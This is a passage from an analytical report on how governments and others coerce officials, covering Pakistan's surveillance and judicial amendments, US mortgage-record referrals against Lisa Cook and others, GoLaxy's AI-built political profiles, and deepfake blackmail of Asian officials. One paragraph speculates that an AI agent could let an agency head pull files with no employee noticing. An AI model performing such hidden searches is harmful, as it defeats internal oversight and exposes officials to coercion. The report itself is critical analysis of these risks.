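A year later Amnesty International and its media partners published *Shadows of Control*, based on a year-long investigation of this system and a national internet firewall. According to Amnesty's summary of the findings, *Pakistan* (2025), the suppliers came from Germany, France, the United Arab Emirates, China, Canada and the United States. Dawn reported that an operator needs only a telephone number to follow a person's calls, emails, browsing history and location. Shahid (2025) reported for Reuters that the system can monitor at least 4 million phones at a time, the same capacity that Sattar heard about.

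The system takes its data from the telephone companies' networks, so it needs no access to the target's phone. Adding another target therefore takes little extra effort, and there is no infected device for an expert to examine later. Unlike Pegasus, the system generally cannot read encrypted messages.

The capacity is far greater than any staff could use by hand. If 4 million people each talk for ten minutes a day, they produce about 670,000 hours of conversation, enough to occupy more than 80,000 listeners for eight hours each. Automatic transcription and LLMs would make a real difference at that volume, although there is no public evidence that Pakistan's agencies use them for it. Putting pressure on a court requires much less listening. Eight judges and nine relatives or friends of each have 80 phones between them and talk for about 13 hours a day, which two listeners could cover. AI would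 save those two people's wages, but a state that can put cameras in a judge's bedroom can presumably afford them. AI would help more with searching thousands of acquaintances for one who has influence over a judge and something to hide.

### The votes for the two amendments

Amending Pakistan's constitution requires the votes of two thirds of the full membership of each house, or 64 of 96 senators and 224 of 336 members of the National Assembly. Sharif's coalition passed its first major change to the courts on the night of 20 October 2024 and its second in November 2025.

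| Amendment | Votes in the Senate (64 needed) | Votes in the National Assembly (224 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 26th, October 2024 | 65 | 225 |
| 27th, November 2025 | 64 | 234 |

In 2024 the coalition had 58 senators, and the religious party JUI-F brought five more after weeks of negotiation over the text. The last two votes came from senators of a small party from Balochistan whose leader, Akhtar Mengal, opposed the amendment. He accused the authorities of using abduction and threats to get those votes. The amendment needed at least one of the two to pass. In the National Assembly the coalition relied on a few members elected with PTI's backing. PTI said that the authorities had abducted some of its legislators or their relatives and offered others money.

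The government denied forcing anyone. It argued that parliament was taking back authority from judges who had removed elected prime ministers, which Pakistan's Supreme Court has done more than once. Most of the evidence for coercion is statements by the losing parties, and nobody has produced documents like the appointment papers and promissory notes from Colombia. But two separate parties made allegations, and some of these came before the vote, so those could not have been excuses for losing.

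Less than three weeks before the 26th Amendment passed, a court ruling made individual legislators more valuable. In 2022 the Supreme Court had held that votes cast against a party's instructions on certain matters, including constitutional amendments, did not count. A bench under Isa overturned that ruling on 3 October 2024, so a defector's vote would count, though the defector could still lose the seat afterwards. In 2010, by contrast, Colombia's Constitutional Court disregarded the votes of five representatives who had defied their party.

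The 27th Amendment needed fewer defectors in the lower house, partly because of the 26th. In July 2024 the Supreme Court had awarded PTI a share of the seats reserved for women and minorities, which would have kept the coalition well short of two thirds. In June 2025 a constitutional bench, a type of panel that the 26th Amendment had introduced, reversed the decision, and most of the disputed seats went to the coalition. The Senate was more difficult because JUI-F now opposed the government. The amendment got exactly the 64 votes it needed there, and it would have failed if either of two senators, one from JUI-F and one from PTI, had not broken with their party.

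### What the amendments changed

Until October 2024, the most senior judge of the Supreme Court became chief justice. Under the 26th Amendment, a parliamentary committee chooses from the three most senior judges. It need not explain why it passed anyone over, according to a Sindh High Court order on a challenge to the committee's first choice. In that first choice, the committee passed over Mansoor Ali Shah and picked Yahya Afridi. The amendment also gave politicians more seats on the Judicial Commission, which appoints judges, and let the commission decide who sat on the constitutional benches.

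The 27th Amendment moved constitutional cases out of the Supreme Court altogether, to a new Federal Constitutional Court. According to the new court, Aminuddin Khan took his oath as its first chief justice on 14 November 2025, a day after its creation, and six judges had joined by 17 November. Khan was one of the two judges who had halted the audio leaks case. The government chose the court's first members. Many democracies have a separate constitutional court, however, and this one may in time become independent.

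Another provision, which mattered more to the six judges, let the state transfer a high court judge without the judge's consent. Four of the six tried to challenge the amendment in the Supreme Court, but its registrar sent them to the new constitutional court (Dawn's *Amid exit speculations, 3 IHC judges 'pack up' chambers*). There they would have had to ask judges to rule against the amendment that had created those judges' jobs.

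### What became of the six judges

The Islamabad court had already begun to change in February 2025, when the government moved three judges there from other provinces. One of them, Sardar Mohammad Sarfraz Dogar, soon became its chief justice. Kayani, the senior judge next in line, had been a candidate for the post. A chief justice decides who hears which case, so control of that office reduces the need for leverage over the other judges. Five of the six (all but Tahir) challenged the transfers and lost, first before a constitutional bench and then before the new court. In September 2025 the same five asked the Supreme Court to limit the chief justice's powers. The Standard's *Five IHC Judges Seek Supreme Court Intervention on Chief Justice Powers* reported their allegation that they faced "retribution" for rulings that powerful people in the executive disliked.

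| Judge | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Mohsin Akhtar Kayani | Transferred to Lahore in April 2026, resigned on 28 October 2026 |
| Babar Sattar | Transferred to Peshawar in April 2026 |
| Saman Rafat Imtiaz | Transferred to the Sindh High Court in April 2026 |
| Tariq Mehmood Jahangiri | Removed over his law degree; the court gave its full reasons in February 2026 |
| Sardar Ejaz Ishaq Khan | Took three months' leave from 8 December 2025 |
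| Arbab Muhammad Tahir | Proposed for transfer to Balochistan; the sponsors withdrew the proposal in April 2026 |

Ejaz Ishaq Khan had recently had heart treatment, and Dawn's *Justice Ejaz of IHC to go on long leave from 8th* also reported talk that he might resign over the 27th Amendment. In July 2026, Sattar received notice to leave his official residence in Islamabad, a normal though unpleasant consequence of a transfer (Mallick, 2026, *Justice Babar Sattar Ordered to Vacate Residence*).

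Jahangiri's case comes closest to records screening. *IHC issues detailed verdict in Justice Jahangiri appointment case* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes a 116-page judgment in which a bench under Dogar found that Jahangiri had never held a valid law degree. University records apparently showed that he had sat his exams under two enrolment numbers and two names. According to Mint's *Pakistan High Court judge who granted relief to Imran Khan*, the court found that he had used a false number in 1988, received a three-year ban for cheating in 1989 and returned under another identity in 1990. Jahangiri accused Dogar of bias and pointed out that the Sindh High Court had suspended the cancellation of his degree, but he did not produce original documents when the bench asked for them.

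The finding may well be correct, but it doesn't explain why anyone checked the degree. Mint notes that the intelligence services vet candidates for the bench, and that nobody had questioned the degree when Jahangiri was appointed. The president of Karachi's bar association argued in a petition before the Sindh High Court (2024) that the university had singled Jahangiri out, and noted that Jahangiri had signed the letter. A fact more than thirty years old can end a career if someone has a reason to search for it. Software that could read thousands of old university files would make such searches easy, provided the files were digitised.

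Chief Justice Afridi opposed the April transfers and refused Dogar's request to convene the Judicial Commission, writing that moving judges without clear justification would be "tantamount to punishment". A third of the commission's members forced the meeting anyway, and a majority approved three transfers, according to Geo News' *IHC's Kayani, Sattar among three judges transferred to other high courts* (2026). The commission also decided to fill the vacated seats only with judges from other high courts. A former president of the Islamabad bar challenged that decision, and on 30 October Dogar withdrew from the case because he had taken part in the decision (Mahmood, *CJ recuses himself from IHC judges transfer case*, 2026).

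In Lahore, Kayani dropped to twelfth in seniority, according to Gulf News' *Pakistan judge quits over growing 'executive interference'*. He resigned more than five years before he was due to retire. In his letter, quoted in Geo News' *Justice Kayani resigns as LHC judge, cites 'executive's growing control' over judiciary* (2026), he mentioned recent surgery but also blamed both amendments for compromising the high courts.

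### Did the government change the courts because pressure had failed?

Pressure does not seem to have made the six judges give in. Sattar kept inquiring into the surveillance system after his family's data appeared online, and in May 2024 a new bench dismissed the petition about Khan's alleged daughter. But the six are a skewed sample, because a judge who gives in has no reason to write to the Supreme Judicial Council. Their letter therefore cannot show how often pressure worked on other judges, such as those in the lower courts, where the six said someone had thrown firecrackers into a judge's house.

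Muneer Malik, the lawyer for five of the judges, argued in 2025 that the letter was the real reason for the transfers into their court. Justice Afghan asked why the prime minister's office should be blamed when the accusations were against intelligence agencies (Dawn's *Justice Naeem Afghan asks why PM being blamed after judges' letter* (2025)). His question is fair, because the ISI formally answers to the government but may not be under its control. The analyst Benazir Shah told Al Jazeera that the government had to explain either a policy of bullying judges or a lack of control over its own spies. If it had no control, one group may have pressured the judges while another rewrote the constitution for different reasons.

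Isa's approaching retirement also explains the 26th Amendment better than the letter does. He was due to retire on 25 October 2024, and under the old rule Shah, who had written the July decision on PTI's reserved seats, would have succeeded him. The amendment passed four days before that date. Even if no judge in Islamabad had ever been bugged, the government would have had an urgent reason to change how the Supreme Court was led.

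The evidence for a link is stronger in what followed. Three of the six could be moved against their will only because of the 27th Amendment, and Afridi, who owed his position to the 26th, thought such transfers looked like punishment. Tahir, who had signed the letter but stayed out of the later lawsuits, kept his place. This pattern only suggests a link, because the sponsors also dropped a proposal to move one of the judges brought in the year before. Most likely, resistance in Islamabad helped determine how the government used its new powers, and perhaps why it wanted the power to transfer judges, but did not start the change.

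If Mengal's accusations are true, coercion of legislators, rather than judges, helped change the courts. Without his two senators, the coalition had 63, one short of the number it needed. The vote count doesn't show whether it would have found a willing senator elsewhere.

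## The United States, 2025 to 2026: mortgage records and public officials

Tariq Mehmood Jahangiri lost his seat on the Islamabad High Court over university records from the 1980s. In the United States in 2025, Bill Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), asked the Justice Department to investigate four public officials over old mortgage records. Three were elected Democrats, and the fourth was Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve, whom a Democratic president had appointed.

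The FHFA oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from lenders, and Pulte chairs both. The companies hold paperwork on millions of borrowers, so few people in government are closer to such records than he is. He cannot charge anyone with a crime and can only send prosecutors a referral, which is a letter asking them to investigate.

The best-known accusations concern how the borrower meant to use a house. Lenders usually charge less for a loan on a home the borrower lives in than on a second home or a rental, because people try harder to keep up the payments on their own home. Pulte accused Cook of claiming in 2021 that two properties, one in Michigan and one in Georgia, were each her principal residence. Lying to a lender can be a crime, but ticking the wrong box by mistake is not. Comparing two loan files can raise suspicion within minutes, but it provides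 little evidence of what the borrower intended.

### Four referrals and one indictment

| Person | Office at the time of the referral | What followed, up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Letitia James | Attorney general of New York | Indicted in October 2025; a judge dismissed the case in November 2025; the government appealed |
| Adam Schiff | Senator from California | An investigation, but no charges |
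| Lisa Cook | Governor of the Federal Reserve | No known charge; President Donald Trump tried to dismiss her, but she remains in office |
| Eric Swalwell | Representative from California | Sued Pulte in November 2025; no known mortgage charge |

Press accounts differ on whether Cook was charged. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Busted Building Dirt File on MAGA Rival* says that prosecutors' cases against James and Cook "ultimately fell apart", which suggests that both women faced charges. But CBS News' *Judge grapples with Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook as Fed governor* reported in August 2025 that Cook faced no civil or criminal charges. The US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts the dispute in detail but mentions no indictment, so Cook's case probably never got beyond an investigation.

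James had won a civil fraud case against Trump and his companies. In September 2025 Trump named her in a social media post demanding that the attorney general, Pam Bondi, act against his adversaries. Lindsey Halligan, a former personal lawyer to Trump who had never worked as a prosecutor, then obtained an indictment of James for bank fraud over her use of a house in Virginia. In November Judge Cameron McGowan Currie ruled that Halligan's appointment was unlawful and dismissed the case, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases* (2026). James denies wrongdoing and says the prosecution was revenge, but the dismissal did not resolve either claim.

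Halligan tried to indict James a second time, but two different grand juries refused, according to Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*. In the United States, a grand jury of ordinary citizens has to approve a serious federal charge. Grand juries hear only the prosecutor's side and rarely refuse. The government also appealed against the dismissal. Foretek (2026), in *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*, reported from the hearing on 15 September that two of the three appeal judges seemed to think the faulty appointment had doomed the case.

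Finding the mortgage records was therefore easier than using them to punish an official. Punishment required a prosecutor, a grand jury and a judge who were willing to go along, and in each case the government lacked at least one of the three.

### A fraud crackdown or a search for opponents

Pulte described the referrals as part of a general crackdown on mortgage fraud. The White House added a constitutional argument based on the president's duty to "take Care" that the laws are faithfully executed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that Trump has maintained that this duty can require removing an official. In his letter to Cook, Trump wrote that the public had to be able to trust the honesty of those who oversee the Federal Reserve. This argument is serious because the Federal Reserve supervises banks,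 and a governor who had knowingly deceived one would be badly placed to do so. The contents of a file can also be true even if it was opened for a bad reason.

Critics think Pulte started with a list of Trump's opponents and looked for something to use against them. According to Mother Jones' *Bill Pulte said he was cracking down on fraud* (2026), he announced the crackdown only after people criticised him for the referrals. Ben Klubes, a former lawyer at the federal housing department, told reporters in August 2025 that checking single loans so closely was unusual, and that picking out three Democratic officials and publishing the details was rarer still (Naftemporiki's *Η Λίσα Κουκ απαντά στον Τραμπ*).

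Around the start of October 2026, Pulte cut the budget of the FHFA's inspector general by more than 60 per cent. The inspector general's office investigates mortgage fraud as well as misconduct inside the agency. Its acting deputy head, James Hodge, told Congress that he would have to lay off about 40 investigators, whose work had helped to secure more than 1,200 convictions, and that the office could no longer investigate mortgage fraud effectively. Pulte replied that the office took a larger share of its agency's spending than comparable offices elsewhere. Hodge was defending his own budget, so his forecast may be too pessimistic. Still, such a deep cut to an office that investigates mortgage fraud suggests that catching fraudulent borrowers was not Pulte's main aim.

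The pattern of targets alone cannot show whether officials were singled out before their files were opened, because an agency can also be selective later, when it decides which findings to refer. Suppose a program scans every loan and flags ten officials, five from each party. If the agency refers only the five from the opposing party, the referrals are selective even though the scan was neutral. An outsider would see the same five referrals if someone had searched for those officials by name. Critics can therefore be right that the referrals were selective even if Pulte is right that the agency had a general programme.

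### Whether AI found the files

In May 2025 Fannie Mae hired Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, for what Fannie Mae called "AI-powered" fraud detection. Pulte later named Palantir when asked about Cook, and some people concluded that an AI system had found her mortgage papers.

No public evidence shows that AI was used to find the mortgage documents of Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. A letter from Bill Pulte, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, to Attorney General Pam Bondi says only that the agency had "obtained" the documents, and the Supreme Court noted that the court record did not contain them. The agency could have found them through a tip, an employee's search for Cook's name, or an automatic scan.

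The timing suggests that the software did not identify James, since Pulte sent her case to the Justice Department in April 2025, a month before Fannie Mae announced the contract. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Fannie Mae's ethics investigators had received internal complaints that senior officials had improperly directed staff to get the mortgage documents of James and others. If that is correct, the search started from names and employees carried it out by hand. The account rests on unnamed sources, and the ethics investigators were still trying to find out who had given the orders.

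A search of this kind does not need AI. Most people sign only a few mortgages in their lives, so an employee with access can read one official's files in an afternoon. Ordinary database software can scan all borrowers for anyone who claimed two principal residences at about the same time, because this only requires comparing dates and checked boxes. An LLM would be more useful for finding facts in scanned letters and loan applications, or for checking hundreds of officials at once for any kind of irregularity.

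An agency might also like to credit software because a scan of every loan singles nobody out, so naming Palantir is a convenient answer to the charge of targeting opponents. That would be a good answer if the agency could show that the program flagged Cook before anyone entered her name, and that it treated other borrowers with similar papers the same way. Logs of who searched for what, and when, would probably settle the question.

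The complaints at Fannie Mae also suggest that automation could matter most by removing people who might notice an improper search. Somebody had to order the search and somebody else had to open the files, which gave others a chance to object. If the head of an agency could get the same documents from an AI agent, no employee would need to know. This would save little in wages, but it would make exposure less likely unless the system kept a log that others could read. The scenario is an inference about what AI could do, and nothing suggests that it happened at the FHFA.

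### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

On 20 August 2025 Pulte posted his letter about Cook on social media. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" Two days later, he told reporters he would fire her if she did not resign. On 25 August he sent her a dismissal letter, the first any president had sent to a governor in the central bank's 111 years.

This was coercion, but it differed from the blackmail Montesinos practised because Pulte published the accusation before Trump made his demand. Trump also asked for Cook's resignation rather than her vote, evidently so that he could replace her. She said she would not be bullied into stepping down because of questions raised in a tweet.

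Cook's seat was harder to take than most because governors serve fourteen-year terms, hers until 2038, and by law a president can remove them only "for cause", which excludes a disagreement about interest rates. She sued. Her lawyers conceded that she might have "erred" on a form, but denied fraud and pointed out that the loans dated from before she joined the board. One of them, Abbe Lowell, told the court that her real offence was refusing to go along with lower interest rates. On 9 September a district judge ordered that she stay in office while the case continued, partly because the judge read "cause" as covering only conduct in office. An appeals court left the order in place, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

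On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four against letting Cook's dismissal take effect. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that she should have had notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. She was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, but not to a trial or even a meeting. A post linking to a news article did not meet that standard.

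The majority also rejected both the government's definition of "cause", which covered almost any concern about a person's conduct or integrity, and Cook's, which covered little more than neglect or wrongdoing in office. The court asked instead how serious the alleged misconduct was and how closely it related to the job. If the threshold were low, Roberts wrote, any past misstep could become a "ready pretext" for removal. A governor would know this, and it would "weigh on him as he decided what to say and how to vote". Roberts was describing how records screening could influence officials without an explicit threat. Everyone on the board has signed forms, and after the first dismissal the others would know that theirs could be used against them.

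The four dissenters gave different reasons. Clarence Thomas thought the alleged fraud was sufficient cause and that the president should be able to dismiss governors at will. Samuel Alito (joined by Neil Gorsuch) and Amy Coney Barrett mainly objected that the court was deciding hard questions too early. One more vote on their side would have put Cook out of office while the case went on.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court held that presidents can dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. The Congressional Research Service calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far. Damaging records are therefore useful mainly against officials whom the law still protects. A president who wants to replace a member of the Federal Trade Commission, for example, no longer needs a reason, and so doesn't need the member's mortgage records.

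### The committee of inquiry

The ruling left Trump free to try again, and in early October 2026 the White House set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" to hear the accusations. Roberts had mentioned an earlier committee of inquiry in his opinion, which President William Howard Taft convened to examine whether he had cause to dismiss two customs officials.

The panel's members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom Trump appointed to lead the agency that handles job discrimination; and Keith Sonderling, Trump's choice for labour secretary. They will advise Trump on whether there is cause to remove Cook, and he will decide. Cook's lawyers called the panel "demonstrably biased", according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). The White House says the hearing will be fair.

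The administration first told Cook to appear on 6 November. On that day the two sides instead asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, as Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported. The hearing is now set for 14 December 2026 (Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*). In a letter released on 17 November, Lowell said that Cook would not attend, but would reconsider if the White House took Hassett off the panel and changed the rules on sharing evidence. He called the panel a façade for a decision already made. The administration has threatened to go ahead without her and draw "adverse inferences" from her absence, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

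If Cook attends, she lends some respectability to a panel of the president's own people. If she stays away, the government can tell the courts that she turned down a chance to respond. The Supreme Court required very little procedure, so a second dismissal may well meet its requirements. The courts would then have to decide whether a disputed form from 2021 is serious enough to count as cause, a question the first attempt left open. The investment bank TD Cowen put Trump's chance of removing her at about 25 per cent, according to the German investor site aktiencheck's *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026).

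### What Cook's seat decides

Cook is one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, who set interest rates on a twelve-member committee with five presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks. Trump wants lower rates. On 28 October 2026 the committee voted ten to two to leave them unchanged, and the two dissenters, Cook and Beth Hammack of the Cleveland bank, wanted to raise them. A cut needed seven votes and got none, so replacing Cook would not have come close to changing the result.

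New appointees may not vote as the president hopes, either. Trump chose Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in May 2026, but the committee still raised rates in September. Trump complained that Warsh should have voted against the increase, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026). Investors expect another rise at the meeting on 8 and 9 December, a few days before Cook's hearing.

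Lisa Cook's vote carries more weight on the Federal Reserve's board, where four of the seven votes make a majority, than on the twelve-member committee that sets interest rates. Newsmax's *Fed's Lisa Cook Pledges to Keep Serving the Public* (2025) described the attempt to fire her as part of Trump's effort to gain a majority on the board, when three governors were his appointees, not counting Jerome Powell, then the chairman. The board must approve the appointment of the regional Fed bank presidents, who hold the committee's other five votes, so a US president who controlled the board could in time influence those votes too. The board's membership has since changed, and Cook's seat may no longer decide who has the majority.

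Cook is not an obstacle to a seizure of power. Low interest rates may help a governing party before an election, but the Federal Reserve does not count votes, decide who may stand or rule on how long a president may serve. In Tsebelis's terms, it is not a veto player over any of those steps. Cook's case matters because the method would work just as well on veto players such as judges, legislators and election officials, who also take out mortgages, pay taxes and fill in forms.

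The method would need adapting for federal judges and senators, though, because a president cannot dismiss them. The threat against them has to be prosecution, and the attempts against James and Schiff have produced no conviction. From outside, the pressure does not seem to have changed Cook's vote either. On 20 November, three weeks before the hearing, she called for further rate rises, though she may simply have been worried about inflation, which was above the Federal Reserve's target. How the affair affected governors whose papers nobody has published is unknown.

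### Todd Blanche's mortgages

One report, if true, describes something much closer to kompromat. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Pulte had also examined the mortgages of Todd Blanche, a Republican and Trump's former defence lawyer. In 2025 Blanche, now attorney general, was the second-ranking official at the Justice Department, and he and Pulte disagreed about the investigations of Trump's adversaries. *Bill Pulte Scrutinized Mortgages of Todd Blanche* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that some officials believed Pulte was collecting information on Blanche and others to undermine them and to make them pursue the investigations faster.

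Blanche was in one respect a more important target than Cook, because a referral goes no further unless prosecutors take it up. A senior Justice Department official who hesitates can therefore stop the whole operation. Leverage over him would have affected every later case. It would also have worked in private, because a prosecutor can speed up an investigation without explaining why.

Pulte's lawyer told the newspaper that any claim that Pulte had examined or reviewed Blanche's files was false. Spokespeople for the FHFA and the Justice Department called the claims an attempt to stir up trouble between the two men. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and the claim about pressure reflects what some officials believed about Pulte's motives. Those officials may have had motives of their own. Blanche was reportedly looking into whether Pulte and others had passed on confidential details of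 the Schiff investigation, so each camp had reason to damage the other.

Nobody has reported that Pulte threatened Blanche. According to The Daily Beast, the search found nothing wrong with Blanche's loans, which included one on his son's home in Florida. Blanche brought no charges against Schiff and later became attorney general. If someone did run this search, they gained no leverage over Blanche, just as the Colombian agency that obtained the bank records of Supreme Court judges gained none over the judges.

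### Who can check the searches

The people at Fannie Mae and the FHFA who looked into the searches soon lost their jobs. Fannie Mae's ethics investigators passed the complaints about James's documents to the FHFA's acting inspector general, Joe Allen. He sent a report to the prosecutors in Virginia, partly because it might contain material that James's lawyers had a right to see. According to the Wall Street Journal, the administration then asked Allen to step down and, around the same time, dismissed about a dozen people from Fannie Mae's ethics and investigations unit. The cuts to the inspector general's budget followed a year later. The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it, and Pulte has given a different reason for the cuts.

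The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, is investigating whether Pulte misused his position to access the mortgage information of Trump's opponents. Pulte can't cut the GAO's budget or dismiss its staff. If the GAO obtains the access records, it may be able to determine whether employees, software or a tip led Pulte to Cook.

Such records do not always exist or survive. In early 2025, teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump created, sought access to databases across the government. In September 2026, the GAO reported that it could not establish what federal data these teams had reached. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that someone used the data against an official, though the GAO's finding is not evidence that anyone did. An official threatened over an old tax or benefits record might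 also have no way to prove where the information came from.

Access also depends on who holds which post. In June 2026 Trump named Pulte acting director of national intelligence, the official who coordinates the country's 18 spy agencies. An opinion piece in Techdirt objected that the agencies' stores of intercepted messages include Americans' communications with people abroad, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Such messages can reveal far more about a person than mortgage files, which mostly cover finances. No evidence has emerged that Pulte searched them. The Daily Beast reports that the Senate quickly rejected the idea of Pulte as intelligence director.

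## AI-built profiles of legislators and faked sexual images of officials

Bill Pulte's agency could obtain officials' mortgage papers because it oversees the companies that keep them. A foreign government has no such authority over another country's legislators, so it has to rely on public, bought or stolen material. The leaked files of GoLaxy, a data company in Beijing, show how one firm uses AI to turn such material into profiles of politicians. Blackmailers have also used AI to fake sexual pictures, which they sent to ministers, legislators and councillors in several parts of Asia.

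### What GoLaxy says its system can do

In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of documents in Mandarin. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he pasted chunks of them into an LLM to see what he had, then brought in Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin and was sceptical at first. The leak apparently came from an employee unhappy about wages and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they predate the best current models.

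GoLaxy calls its product the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, breaks the system into four stages, as summarised in The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Software first follows political news and social media and measures how people feel about a subject, then picks out the important accounts. Generative AI writes posts in several styles for particular audiences, and hundreds of fake accounts publish them, comment and repost. GoLaxy says it filtered 180,000 Twitter users down to about 3,000 key actors and just over 100 opinion leaders when China was imposing a national security law on Hong Kong.

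In *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), an essay first printed in The New York Times and then in The Salt Lake Tribune, Goldstein and Benson called this kind of propaganda "operational" and sophisticated. The evidence is weaker than their wording suggests. Some of the leaked pages are a sales pitch, apparently written for senior people at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the company had reason to exaggerate. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had used GoPro to write and spread posts automatically, or whether its campaigns had worked.

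### What the profiles contain

The Vanderbilt researchers reported profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. Accounts differ on who the 117 are. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* calls them sitting lawmakers, while The New York Times describes them as current and former members, all Republicans. Doublethink Lab found a dashboard with data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from January 2021 to January 2023. Because the numbers match, somebody may have misread the name of the Congress as a count of people, in which case the files would cover more than 500 legislators. Alternatively, GoLaxy may have had both the dashboard and a smaller set of profiles.

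The documents include names and photographs from the American profiles, but according to The New York Times they do not show how detailed the data are or how GoLaxy uses them. Former US officials told the newspaper that they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation in the United States.

The Taiwanese files are much fuller. Taipei Times (2026) reports 170 detailed files on politicians, with their party, career, birthplace, residence, education, religion and a short biography. A reference book would contain much the same information, and the list includes no debts, affairs or offences. GoLaxy also had about 23 million household registration records from closed sources, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. These would be more useful for pressuring an official, because they presumably show who the official's relatives are and where they live. In Pakistan, according to the six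 judges, men trying to pressure one of them abducted his brother-in-law.

Two parts of GoLaxy's work resemble the search for a pivotal official. Its database lets a user ask which politicians from the "pan-blue" camp, the parties friendlier to China, control choke points in Taiwan's political system. Another project was to read at least 50,000 news articles and sort the people in them into hardliners, friends, a swing group and an objective group, with at least 1,000 names in each. A vote buyer would start with the swing group, since Snyder found that it is worth paying most to those slightly opposed to a change. But GoLaxy wanted the lists for campaigns to divide Taiwanese society. They would add little in a single close vote in a national legislature, because journalists in Colombia and Mexico found the likely waverers without such a system. They might help more with the thousands of local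 politicians whom no newspaper follows closely.

### GoLaxy's reply and later findings

GoLaxy denies nearly all of this. It told The New York Times that it had built no bot network, had done no work on Hong Kong or on elections, and had no ties to any government body. It described its products as "mainly based on open-source data" and said it did not specially collect data on US officials. Its claim to have no government ties is hard to believe, because a state research institute founded the company and the leaked client list includes the Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. GoLaxy also removed references to its national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it. The American profiles could still be based mainly on open-source data, as the company says.

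Later research suggests that GoLaxy is less exceptional and less capable than it first seemed. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, describes it as one of many firms competing in a large Chinese industry that monitors public opinion, mostly for domestic customers such as local governments, courts, hospitals and tax bureaus. GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating fake accounts on Facebook. To avoid detection, it made each fake person post from one device, with a stable internet address and a fixed time zone, which raises the cost of every additional account. Ohlberg concludes that fully autonomous systems are still mostly in testing and warns against exaggerating what they can do. Doublethink Lab confidently identified only four accounts run by GoLaxy, and the company's own engineers had followed or befriended two of them.

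No known coerced vote is connected to GoLaxy, and the published findings don't show anyone using a profile to threaten a legislator. The company's work is foreign influence aimed at public opinion. But a government could commission similar software to study its own legislators, and it would have the tax files, prosecutors and public jobs that a foreign company lacks.

### Blackmail emails to ministers and councillors

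A blackmailer with image software can fake sexual images of a politician using only a photograph of their face, and politicians publish many such photographs. Montesinos needed a brothel fitted with hidden cameras to get sexual material on people.

The method appeared in Taiwan before it reached ministers elsewhere. In July 2023, male staff at Taipei City Hospital reported emails containing black-and-white pictures of themselves in bed with a woman. The sender told them to keep a low profile and make contact through a messaging app, and police traced the emails to China, according to Taipei Times (2023). In spring 2024, similar pictures arrived by post in Singapore, where the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, and two other members of parliament announced on social media that they had received such letters and gone to the police, according to Bernama's *Singapore Fm, Several Mps Receive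 Letters With Fake Distasteful Images, Threats* (2024). That November, officials in several places received waves of emails within a few weeks.

| Place and time | Known recipients | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, March and April 2024 | More than 170 people who reported letters, most of them not identified | Reply to an email address, then pay | One victim lost $20,000; police investigated 12 people and said they would charge one |
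| South Korea, November 2024 | 30 local councillors, all men | Cryptocurrency worth about $50,000 | Police investigation |
| Hong Kong, November 2024 | More than 100 people, including legislators | Money | No money lost and no arrests by 18 December 2024 |
| Singapore, November 2024 | More than 100 recipients in over 30 agencies | Cryptocurrency worth $50,000 | No loss reported by 28 November 2024 |

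The figures for the Singapore letters come from the Singapore Police Force's *12 Persons Investigated Following Police Investigations Into Extortionary Mails Involving Manipulated Photographs* (2024). Police suspected the 12 of supplying bank accounts and SIM cards to criminal syndicates abroad, so they were probably helpers rather than the people who made the pictures. One of them, a 23-year-old woman, was to be charged over unauthorised access to computer material.

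Twelve political office-holders in Singapore, five of them cabinet ministers, received extortion emails with deepfake images in November 2024, according to The Star's *Political office holders, govt agencies among over 100 victims of blackmail* (2024). The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024) reports that all the emails had the same text and picture, with only the face changed. The sender seems to have taken the faces from public sites such as LinkedIn. The ministry told officials to report such emails to the police immediately, and advised the public to stay calm and ignore instructions to make contact or send money.

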